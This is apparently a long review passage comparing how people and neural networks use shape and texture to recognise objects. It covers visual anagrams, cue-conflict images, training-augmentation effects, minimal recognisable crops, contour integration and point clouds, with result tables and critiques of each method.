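Frankensteins reveal insensitivity to arrangement, but they are an awkward way to measure sensitivity, because more sensitive observers score lower. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, devised a test in which sensitivity raises the score. They used pairs of images made of the same 16 square patches, which show, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. An image generator makes such a pair by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step it calculates how to make the picture look more like a wolf in the first order and more like an elephant in the second, then applies a compromise between the two changes.

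The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model identifies both images. A network that treats an image as an unordered bag of patches must give both images in a pair the same label, because they contain the same patches. It could name every wolf correctly, and so get half of all the images right, but it would still score zero because the score requires both. A model that identifies each image with a probability of 0.8, independently of the other, would score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

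Shape bias measures how often a model classifies an image by its shape when shape and texture disagree. A model that is excellent at using both can score poorly because it sometimes classifies by texture. The configural score also avoids this problem, because it doesn't require a model to choose between shape and texture.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, including CNNs, transformers and hybrids of the two, and found that their performance varied widely. The best were vision transformers trained either on images alone or on images with captions. Meta's DINOv2 learned from images alone, by being trained to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, which are later relatives of CLIP, learned from images with captions.

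Reordering the patches changes the image along the seams between them, so a network might recognise the elephant from a short piece of contour that crosses a seam, without using the whole shape. Doshi and colleagues tested this possibility with BagNet, a CNN of the type that Funke and colleagues used on their closed outlines, which can only respond to small regions of an image. BagNet stayed at chance even though those regions straddle the seams, so the best models must use information that isn't available in a small region.

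Doshi and colleagues then tested how the high-scoring transformers do this by blocking attention between patches according to their distance. Performance on the pairs collapsed when the networks lost their long-range interactions. They also found that activity reflected the shared patches in the earlier layers and the whole object from about halfway through the networks. The networks had never trained with attention blocked, so part of the collapse may have happened because blocking it impaired them generally. Still, together with the BagNet result, this is good evidence that these models combine distant parts of an image, which Baker's group had looked for in CNNs and not found.

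In a conference abstract, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) still describe it as an open question whether any current architecture supports holistic shape perception like that of people. That caution is sensible because a high score shows that a model's labels depend on arrangement, but this dependence could still differ considerably from ours. The patches also contain fur, eyes and ears, so the anagrams never require a model to rely on shape alone.

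### Outlines filled with crosses

In a study published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. According to the news agency report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (dpa-AFX, 2026), the researchers systematically altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no contour. A third kind was filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the object's inner details but removed its usual outline.

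None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever only the overall silhouette identified the object. Models trained on images together with text came closer to human accuracy overall than conventional classifiers did, but not when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

The most striking failures came in a follow-up experiment, in which Kato and colleagues filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still easily named shapes such as a cat or a butterfly, but most of the networks failed completely and gave labels such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" and "nematode".

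All four of those are ImageNet categories, which suggests that at least some of the networks were choosing from the usual 1,000 labels. Such a network takes no instructions, so "crossword puzzle" is an understandable answer to a picture full of little crosses. In 2018 Baker and colleagues had described what they called the latency problem, in which a network may contain usable information about shape that a stronger cue overrides. The crosses show which cue had more influence on the answer, but not that the network contains no information about the cat's shape. The plain silhouettes are less open to this objection because they contain no competing pattern, and the networks did worse than people on those too.

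It is unclear how far the result extends to the newest systems. The newspaper ABC Color (2026) quotes him as telling reporters that no model had fully reproduced human patterns of recognition, and it describes the models tested as including dozens of the best networks. Neither it nor the German reports, including one by the broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026), names any of the models. The reports establish that image-text models were included, but that term covers both the original CLIP and the large multimodal models that people now use through a chat window. The study is therefore good evidence that people outperform a very wide range of networks on global shape. It can't be cited as evidence about current frontier models unless they were among the 200 tested, and the published accounts don't indicate that they were.

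### Whether networks need a new design

In 2026, some researchers were still arguing that CNNs cannot learn global shape through more or better training and need a new kind of architecture. They argue that a CNN works through local filters, and that nothing in its design represents how two distant parts relate or which contour belongs to which object. The experiments with circles and squares support this view, since the networks remained insensitive to arrangement even after training in which the local pieces were useless. Baker and Elder's failed modifications also support it.

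The high scorers on the anagrams are ordinary models, trained for general purposes without a special module for shape. They refute the broad claim that today's neural networks in general respond only to local features. They don't refute the narrower claim about CNNs, often made alongside it, because the three that Doshi and colleagues single out are all transformers. They even fit that claim rather well if attention counts as the new kind of architecture, since their performance collapsed without long-range attention.

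Related work on three-dimensional shape also suggests that architecture matters to some extent. Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way humans do?* (2026) describes a comparison of people and networks on objects reduced to sparse clouds of points, in which people can still recognise a chair, for example. Models came closer to human performance when their design built up the shape in stages, from small local groups of points to larger structures. CNNs also work in stages, so this result doesn't favour attention as such.

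The anagram scores can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the top models differ from a standard ResNet-50 in almost every way. They are transformers, but they also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, and they learned by matching crops or captions instead of predicting one of 1,000 labels. Baker and Elder guessed that the training task holds networks back, in which case DINOv2 may owe its score to learning without labels. Training a CNN on the same images as DINOv2, with the same objective, and testing it on the same pairs would help separate these explanations. The argument for a new architecture would be much weaker if the CNN scored about as well as DINOv2, and much stronger than it is now if the CNN stayed near the bottom, since the current evidence against CNNs comes mainly from networks trained to label photographs.

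## Images whose shape and texture disagree

Silhouettes show how well a network copes without texture. Ordinary photographs contain both shape and texture, and either may be enough to name the object. To find out which determines the answer, researchers make cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. The best-known example, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, is a cat with elephant skin. People see a cat, but ResNet-50's first label was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 64%, followed by "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan".

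### Making a cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made the picture by style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another. The method runs a photograph of a cat through a trained CNN and records the activity at each position in a late layer, which captures the cat's layout. It then runs a close-up of elephant skin through the same CNN and records how strongly the responses of different filters correlate, averaged over the whole picture. That average captures which patterns occur together but not where they occur. Finally, the method adjusts the pixels of a new picture, step by step, until its activity is close to the cat photograph's and its filter correlations are close to the elephant skin's. The new picture has the cat's contours, and wrinkled grey skin covers all of it, including the background.

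The researchers started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, both spread evenly over the 16 categories. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. Bottles have no characteristic surface, so the bottle texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly. Combining the photographs with the textures gave 1,280 images, but the 80 that took shape and texture from the same category did not count. Ten people did the usual 16-category task with these images and were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

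### Shape bias

The result is a score called shape bias, the share of shape choices among all choices for either shape or texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cue-conflict images and gives 180 shape answers, 620 texture answers and 200 others. Its shape bias is 180 divided by 800, or 22.5%, because the calculation excludes the 200 other answers. A network with 18 shape answers, 62 texture answers and 920 others would also score 22.5%, although it recognised the shape or texture in only 8% of the images. The score therefore means little without the share of answers that matched either cue. In one later test, about 40% of ResNet-50's answers matched neither.

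People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four ImageNet-trained CNNs scored far lower, at 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

### Training on painted photographs

One explanation is that networks can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture. A network that can tell a lemur from a bear by its fur need not learn much about the shape of either. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from about 79,000. A lemur keeps its outline, but its fur becomes brushstrokes that have nothing to do with lemurs. They used a faster style-transfer method than the one behind the cue-conflict images, so a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by learning the quirks of one method.

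ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet. The architecture was unchanged, so it alone can't have determined the original 22%. Painted images also seem to require information from larger regions. A BagNet limited to regions of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When trained on painted images, it did so for only 10% of them, compared with 79% for ResNet-50.

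A high shape bias does not show that a network uses an object's global shape. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023), a review, notes that when Baker and Elder tested networks on rearranged animals, a ResNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet was as insensitive to the rearrangement as the others. The contours in a cue-conflict image include local pieces such as a cat's ear, and a network can give the "shape" answer from one of those, so it can have a high shape bias without a high configural shape score.

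The network trained on painted images beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried, without having trained on any of them, and on some it equalled people. The exception was blur, perhaps because paintings are full of sharp edges. Training on painted and ordinary images together also improved accuracy on 13 of the 15 kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with simulated noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage, and reduced the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues argued that snow and noise easily destroy texture but leave shape fairly intact, which would also explain why people are robust to them.

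### What in the training causes the bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the part of ImageNet training that makes networks rely on texture. To check whether CNNs have trouble learning shape, they first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images whose shape and texture conflict. Their cleanest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, where "shape" and "texture" differ only in size. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

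The most important cause turned out to be data augmentation, the random changes that engineers make to training images to help a network generalise. The standard recipe crops each photograph at random, sometimes down to 8% of its area, and enlarges the crop. A crop that small may show a dog's fur and none of its outline. Central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other changes to the images raised it too, and the effects added up. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

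| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes to more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

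The last network classified images by shape more often than by texture, without training on any painted images. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points.

The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, which learns without labels by producing similar outputs for altered copies of one picture, gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But a network trained with labels on images altered in the same way reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's advantage. Architecture made little difference in these experiments. Replacing convolution in ResNet-50 with attention limited to nearby positions lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%.

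Hermann and colleagues also found that texture-biased networks contain considerable information about shape. They froze each trained network and fitted a simple classifier to its internal activity. Using activity from AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifier identified the shape category of 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture category of 65.6%, where guessing would give 6.25%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Some of the shape information disappeared in the last layers, which produce the label. Low shape bias therefore results partly from how a network uses the information it extracts from the image.

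### Very large models and image generators

The gap between people and the best models closed in 2023. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a shape bias of 87%, then a record, for ViT-22B, a Google transformer trained on about 4 billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) soon reported higher shape biases for models built to generate images.

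Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from captions, can also be used to classify existing pictures. Researchers try a caption for each category and choose the one with which the generator accounts for the picture best, for example by removing added noise most accurately. On the cue-conflict images, Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti, another Google generator, 92%. The shape bias of individual people ranges from 92% to 99%.

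Learning to remove noise may partly explain the generators' shape bias, since noise in training also raised shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. It can't be the whole reason, because Parti, which builds a picture piece by piece, doesn't learn by removing noise. Size alone doesn't explain it either, because all three generators are smaller than ViT-22B and learned from less data.

Ordinary classifiers still show texture bias, even though not all neural networks do. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Standard networks mostly followed texture, but adding language guidance during training shifted them markedly towards shape.

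### Asking for the shape or the texture

A vision-language model that answers in words can follow instructions, unlike a standard classifier. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed such models the cue-conflict images with a lettered list of the 16 categories and asked which option fitted best. The models, now old, dated from 2023 and early 2024. Their shape bias ranged from about 53% to 74%, well above ResNet-50's and well below people's.

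The researchers then changed the prompt to ask for the shape or the texture. Asking for the shape often made little difference, which suggests that the models named the shape by default. Asking for the texture had more effect. The researchers also had a language model write prompts and revise them based on their scores. Using the best of these prompts, the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72%, while the share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture changed little. The search used the test images themselves, so the results show that prompts can steer the bias but don't measure how well those prompts would work on new images.

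In most of these models, the prompt reaches only the language model, and the part that processes the image produces the same output whatever the question. So if a new prompt changes the answer from "cat" to "elephant", that output must have contained evidence for both. The language model's ranking of the possible answers then reflected almost only one of them. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture categories were the two highest-ranked options for only 17.7% of the images.

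Instructions affect people's answers in much the same way. In a control experiment from the original study, ten observers were told to name the texture and ignore the shape, and their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%. Some of the human score therefore reflects how people interpret the task, but a good part does not, because the observers still named the shape most of the time when told to ignore it.

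### Weakening one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what cue-conflict images measure. A network may follow texture in a conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, even if it relies mainly on something else in normal photographs. They also have three complaints about the images and the procedure:

- The textures contain colours and pieces of contour as well as texture.
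- The texture covers the background too, so there is more of it to detect than of the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons that looked like silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The icons can hardly explain a human score of 96%, though they may have swayed some answers when people were unsure. The background is a more serious problem. Baker and colleagues put their retextured silhouettes on plain backgrounds, and VGG-19 favoured neither shape nor texture, although it rarely gave the label for either.

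Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 photographs from the 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. They shuffled nine large patches to disrupt global shape or 36 small ones to disrupt local shape too, smoothed away texture with a filter that spares edges, or removed colour. Twenty people, choosing from written names this time, and twelve models classified the results. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

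| Observer | Large patches shuffled | Small patches shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

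The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when images were cut into small patches and shuffled than when they were smoothed, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relies mainly on local shape. Better training removed much of this weakness without changing the architecture, and CLIP's results were very close to people's.

The comparison between shape and texture is not entirely fair, because the treatments differ in strength. In the researchers' measurements on ImageNet photographs, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture (0.52 of the original value), while shuffling small patches left less than a fifth of the shape (0.18). A network that depended heavily on texture could still do quite well with half of it. The researchers acknowledge that their treatments reduce a cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling also adds artificial edges between patches. The experiment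 is good evidence that ResNet-50 relies heavily on local shape, but only weak evidence that it doesn't also rely heavily on texture.

Some of the dispute is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues call a picture full of bottles a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would count each bottle's contour as local shape. Both describe a network that relies on small regions of the image. Their results are also compatible where they measure different things, since a network can follow texture when the cues conflict and still lose more accuracy when an image's local shapes are broken up than when its texture is suppressed.

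### Learning categories that either cue predicts

People and networks have had different experiences before they take any of these tests. Teaching both of them new categories removes some of that difference. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* describes experiments in which Malhotra and colleagues did this with invented figures. Both the shape of a figure and another feature, such as the colour of one patch, predicted its category. People almost always learned the shapes, except in one experiment where the other feature was the colour of a large part of the figure. When shape did not predict the category, they struggled to learn the categories at all, even after the experimenters told them which feature to use.

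The networks learned something about shape, since they stayed above chance when the other feature was missing, but whenever the two disagreed they consistently followed the other feature. In earlier experiments, Malhotra and colleagues added a single pixel to photographs, and its colour indicated the category. Networks trained on these relied on the pixel so much that they did badly on photographs without it, sometimes no better than chance. Texture may therefore be just one of many easy cues that a network will use if the training images allow it. The comparison with people is still uneven, because adults have spent years learning that things with the same name tend to have the same shape.

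In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that convolution itself causes texture bias, which is another reason to develop new architectures. Kayyam criticises the cue-conflict images because their backgrounds contain texture, and Burgert and colleagues' images because the weakened cue remains partly visible. Kayyam trained small networks on 5,000 tiny images in which every square was striped and every circle was dotted. When Kayyam swapped the patterns, accuracy collapsed because the networks still answered according to pattern.

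But the networks in this experiment included a transformer and a simple network without any convolution, and these also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the experiment is poor evidence that convolution causes texture bias. Hermann and colleagues raised a CNN's shape bias to 55% by changing only the augmentation, which is also evidence against the claim. Kayyam replies that augmentation changes a network's answers but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias returns under new conditions. That may be right, but this experiment can't show it, because it used only tiny squares and circles.

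### Whether shape bias makes a network robust

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised both shape bias and robustness, but the wide variety in the painted images' appearance might have produced the robustness by itself. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of shape bias from that of variety by training 18-layer ResNets on different kinds of altered images from 20 ImageNet categories. Some were edge maps, which resemble line drawings and contain shape without texture. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs and were about equally accurate on clean ones.

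The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape or by texture, the shape bias that follows from these counts, and the average accuracy on images with the ImageNet-C corruptions:

| Altered images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
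| Painted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then painted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Painted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Painted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues judged shape bias mainly by the number of shape answers, so they ranked the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on painted photographs. The usual formula for shape bias reverses that order, which weakens one of their comparisons. Their results still support the conclusion that increasing shape bias does not necessarily make a network more robust to corrupted images. Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images, and the most robust network had the lowest shape bias of the five trained on altered images. Further experiments with 200 categories and deeper networks gave similar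 results.

Hermann and colleagues' results are similar for sketches, where shape bias ought to help most. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose by 7 points as shape bias increased from 19.5% to 36.1%, but accuracy barely changed as shape bias increased further to 62.2%. ViT-22B set records for both shape bias and accuracy on distorted images, but it was trained on billions of images, so it might well have set both records even if the two were unrelated.

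A higher shape bias is not enough to make a network robust, and it seems mostly to accompany robustness rather than cause it. Mummadi and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to training images that vary a lot in style but still look roughly like photographs. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. Reduced dependence on texture may still play a smaller role, because every network that became more robust in their experiments also became less dependent on texture.

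They also found that the ordinary network needed little adjustment. They kept its filters fixed and used blurred images to retrain only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' outputs. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. Retraining the same numbers on painted images instead raised the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 130. The filters learned from ordinary photographs could evidently support both shape and texture answers, but the network had given little weight to the features that survive blur or carry shape.

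## Fragments, two-tone images and minimal crops

Silhouettes and cue-conflict images keep an object's outline whole, but psychologists have also long tested people on pictures with much of the outline missing, to find out how little they need to recognise an object. Recognition depends on how much of the outline remains, which parts remain and what the viewer already knows. This makes it hard to give people and networks an equal test.

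### Three classic tests

Eugene Gollin's 1960 test uses line drawings of common objects with pieces of the line missing. The viewer sees five versions of each drawing, from least to most complete, and tries to name the object (*Gollin Figure Test*, Encyclopedia.pub, 2022). Children get much better at this between the ages of two and five. People who retake the test later recognise the objects from less complete versions than before. So do patients with amnesia who don't recall taking the test, which means the improvement doesn't require a conscious memory of the drawings.

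Craig Mooney's two-tone images, from the 1950s, contain only black and white. A simple way to make one is to turn the parts of a photograph darker than some threshold black and the rest white. Shadows then merge with dark surfaces, so some of the object's edges disappear, and the edges of shadows look like edges of the object. At first a viewer may see only blotches. After seeing the original photograph, the same viewer sees a face or a dog in the blotches, and usually can't stop seeing it. The image hasn't changed, so the difference must come from what the viewer now knows.

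In 1998, Cassandra Moore and Patrick Cavanagh used two-tone images of unfamiliar objects to test whether people can work out a solid shape without already knowing the object. They rarely could, even when the objects consisted of simple volumes like cylinders. This is a problem for Biederman's theory of recognition by components, in which the viewer finds the volumes first and identifies the object from them. But the theory starts from edges, which two-tone images corrupt, so the result may only show that people need another method when the edges are bad.

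Biederman's own test, contour deletion, supports his theory better. It removes pieces of line from a drawing, either from the middle of the lines or from the corners and junctions between parts. In a drawing of a cup, viewers can bridge gaps halfway along the sides by continuing the lines, but gaps where the handle joins the body make it much harder to tell that there is a handle. Biederman reported that people made more errors when the corners were missing than when the same amount of line was missing elsewhere, so the percentage of line that remains is a poor measure of how hard a picture is to recognise. In the worst cases, where the remaining lines also suggested false connections, people usually failed even when they had time to look.

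### The smallest recognisable crop

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can still recognise. They cropped a picture or reduced its resolution step by step, asking people to name the object each time, until any further reduction made more than half of them fail. The pieces left at that point are called minimal recognisable images. Their resolution averages about 15 image samples, and people's accuracy drops abruptly if the images are reduced slightly further.

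The size of this drop is the recognition gap:

$$\text{recognition gap} = \text{share who recognise the minimal crop} - \text{share who recognise the reduced crop}$$

If 90% of people recognise a crop and only 20% recognise a slightly smaller one, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer models tested on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked and that are "critical for recognition".

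But these were the crops at which people's accuracy dropped. A network whose accuracy drops just as sharply at other crops would have a small gap here, because it would recognise both versions or neither. Funke and colleagues therefore searched for the crops at which a network's own recognition drops, using BagNet, which can process very small images. Starting from a whole photograph, they made several smaller or coarser versions, kept the one to which the network gave the highest probability of the correct category, and repeated this until that probability was below 0.5 for every new version. On Ullman and colleagues' photographs, the network's average gap was 0.99. For a pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

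The network's drop of 0.99 and the human drop of 0.71 are measured differently, so they don't show that the network is more sensitive than people. The human figure is a difference between the shares of people who got each crop right, and people vary, whereas the network's is a difference between two probabilities from a single network, and networks often give probabilities close to 0 or 1. A closer comparison would use the share of many different networks that get each crop right. The sharp drop is not unique to BagNet. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020) also reports one, using its own computational versions of minimal images.

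The result reverses when a machine search, rather than people, picks the fragile crops. Funke and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix that did this and found a moderately large gap for the network and a small one for people. Ullman and colleagues' reasoning would then imply that people lack features critical for recognition, which is absurd.

Ullman and colleagues' claim that models lack people's sensitivity to small changes therefore doesn't hold in general. There is still evidence that people and models depend on different details, since they fail at different crops. Ullman and colleagues also reported that models did not learn to recognise minimal images as well as people do. Funke and colleagues' experiment doesn't address this, because a network that recognises the minimal crops found for it may still be poor at recognising those found for people.

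Later studies of the human crops suggest that people do more with them than match a pattern. *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) found that people could consistently point out several parts inside a minimal image, but lost this ability when they could no longer recognise the image. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) reported that recognition of minimal images keeps improving for hundreds or even thousands of milliseconds. With very long viewing, people recognised them about as often as they recognised whole objects shown for 50 milliseconds and then masked. The extra time could allow recurrent processing, or deliberate guessing and checking. In either case, the 200 milliseconds of the 16-category task would be too short to show what people can do with such crops.

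According to the same study, this fragility rarely matters in ordinary life because many overlapping minimal images usually cover an object. Each is enough by itself to identify the object, so people can still recognise it when a few are lost.

### Outlines in pieces

Contour integration means linking separate pieces of an edge into one continuous contour. People can recognise objects from very few pieces. *Spatial and temporal proximity as factors in shape recognition* describes experiments that replaced an object's outline with spaced dots, flashed in succession for a tenth of a millisecond each. People still named the objects far more often than they would by chance.

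Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on fragmented outlines. They took 48 photographs of everyday objects, four from each of 12 categories such as banana, boot and lamp, extracted the contours, and placed either short line segments or round dots along them. Each segment pointed in the direction of the contour, which a single dot can't show. The fullest pictures had as many segments or dots as would fit without overlapping, and the sparsest had 12% of that number.

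Half the people saw segments and half saw dots. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. Everyone began with the sparsest pictures and worked up to complete contours and colour photographs, so they might have learned from the earlier pictures, as people do in Gollin's test. To check, the researchers showed ten other people only the fullest fragmented pictures, the contours and the photographs. This group's accuracy was no different.

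The networks took the test in two ways. Those that produce ImageNet labels gave their usual answers, which the researchers converted to the 12 categories. All the networks also took it with a decoder, a simple classifier fitted to the activity in the last layer but one. Each decoder learned from 120 new pictures with the same level of fragmentation as the test. The curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results for people and for ready-made networks give these accuracies, where guessing would score 8%:

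| Observer | 12% of elements | 35% of elements | 100% of elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Networks using their ImageNet labels | 7% | 11% | 15% |
| Networks with a decoder | 25% | 35% | 44% |

Each doubling of the number of elements raised accuracy by about 20 points for people, but only 6 for the networks with a decoder and 3 for the other networks. On the sparsest pictures, the networks with a decoder were as accurate as people, probably because the decoders, unlike the people, had been trained on equally sparse pictures of the same categories.

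The size of the training set explained most of the wide variation in the networks' accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.33 for computation per image, and the type of architecture mattered relatively little. Only networks trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human accuracy. A May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same instructions as the human observers, came close to human accuracy without a decoder.

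Lonnqvist and colleagues also calculated each observer's integration bias, which is its accuracy on segments minus its accuracy on dots. People did clearly better with segments. Networks did too on average, but by less, and their advantage tended to be larger when they were trained on more images (a correlation of 0.59). The researchers concluded from this that networks can learn contour integration from data and don't need it built in.

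That is plausible, but integration bias doesn't measure contour integration alone. A segment shows the edge's direction at one place, which helps even an observer that never links segments together. Another of their experiments raises the same doubt. They trained small ResNets on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of its photographs, and the networks had a higher shape bias than one trained on Stylized-ImageNet. This also happened when the fragments were all dots. Dots have no direction, so the higher shape bias can't depend on learning to link aligned segments. The training also slightly lowered accuracy on colour photographs.

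Members of the same group were more cautious a year later. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, a conference abstract by Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), reports that all the networks were far below people on fragments and that their contour integration seemed unrelated to how well they recognise objects in general. The group also asks whether recognising contours and recognising objects are separate processes in people too. The apparent lack of a relationship in networks is hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, which reported a correlation of 0.67 between integration bias and ImageNet accuracy among 50 networks. "Far below" also describes the networks that used their own labels better than it describes the best ones with a decoder, which averaged 55% over all the conditions, including contours and colour photographs, against 59% for people. The abstract doesn't mention GPT-4o.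 The link between contour integration and object recognition is less settled than the 2025 title suggests.

### Grouping without feedback

A stricter test would change only whether the pieces line up. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) used pairs of pictures that each contain 256 small striped patches. In one picture, 12 of the patches line up along a hidden path. In the other, those 12 are in the same places but point in random directions. Neuroscientists have usually attributed people's ability to find such a path to sideways connections between neurons in early vision, or to feedback from later stages, and AlexNet has neither.

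When AlexNet had been trained only on ImageNet, a simple classifier reading its activity could tell whether a path was present in at most 68% of pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning AlexNet on the task raised this to 94.3%. The researchers then tested whether the network was only detecting patches that were close together and pointed in similar directions. They shifted the patches up to 8 pixels off the path, which preserved both properties. Accuracy fell almost to chance, so the network relied on the patches lining up.

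The units in each successive layer of AlexNet cover a larger part of the image, reaching 195 pixels across in the fifth. Doshi and colleagues built variants whose fifth-layer units cover only 11 to 33 pixels. When fine-tuned and read out from that layer, the variants detected the path in 52 to 71% of pictures, compared with 89% for AlexNet. Yet the worst variant scored only about 10 points below AlexNet on ImageNet, which is further evidence that a network can classify photographs fairly well without linking distant parts of an image.

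How closely a fine-tuned network resembled people depended on the paths it was trained on. The 78 people in the experiment easily found nearly straight paths but had more trouble as the bends got sharper. A network fine-tuned on all kinds of path was too good at sharp bends to match people, and its results correlated only weakly with theirs picture by picture (0.19). For a network fine-tuned only on paths that turn by 20 degrees at each patch, the correlation was 0.77, almost as high as the consistency of people's own answers allows. *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025), the Kempner Institute's account of the work, quotes Doshi as saying that this is also the most likely curvature in natural images. That would explain why human vision favours it.

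These experiments show that contour integration doesn't require feedback, but they don't show that people integrate contours without it, and Doshi says that recurrence may still be important. They also don't show that networks trained to recognise objects normally link contours. Without fine-tuning, ResNet-50 reached 69% and a vision transformer only 58%. Attention between distant patches, which the best models needed for the visual anagrams, was therefore not sufficient here. The transformer's score may be too low, because its classifier might have needed more examples or different training settings.

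### Objects made of points

Point clouds have no lines, only scattered points on an object's surface. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* (Fu, Kellman and Lu, 2026), which the Santa Fe Institute announced, compared how people and networks recognise objects from these points. People watched a cloud of black points rotate for three seconds and then chose among ten names, such as chair, piano and airplane. The networks received each point's exact 3-D position, whereas people had to work out depth from the movement.

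A full point cloud had 1,024 points. With about 205 left, people still identified 86.4% of the objects. A network called Point Transformer identified 87.1%, but DGCNN, which is based on convolution, identified only 48.6%. Both networks had trained on clouds with up to 87.5% of the points missing, so Point Transformer's score is weaker evidence of generalisation, and a lack of sparse examples can't explain DGCNN's failure. People did better than both networks on upside-down objects, which were absent from the training set.

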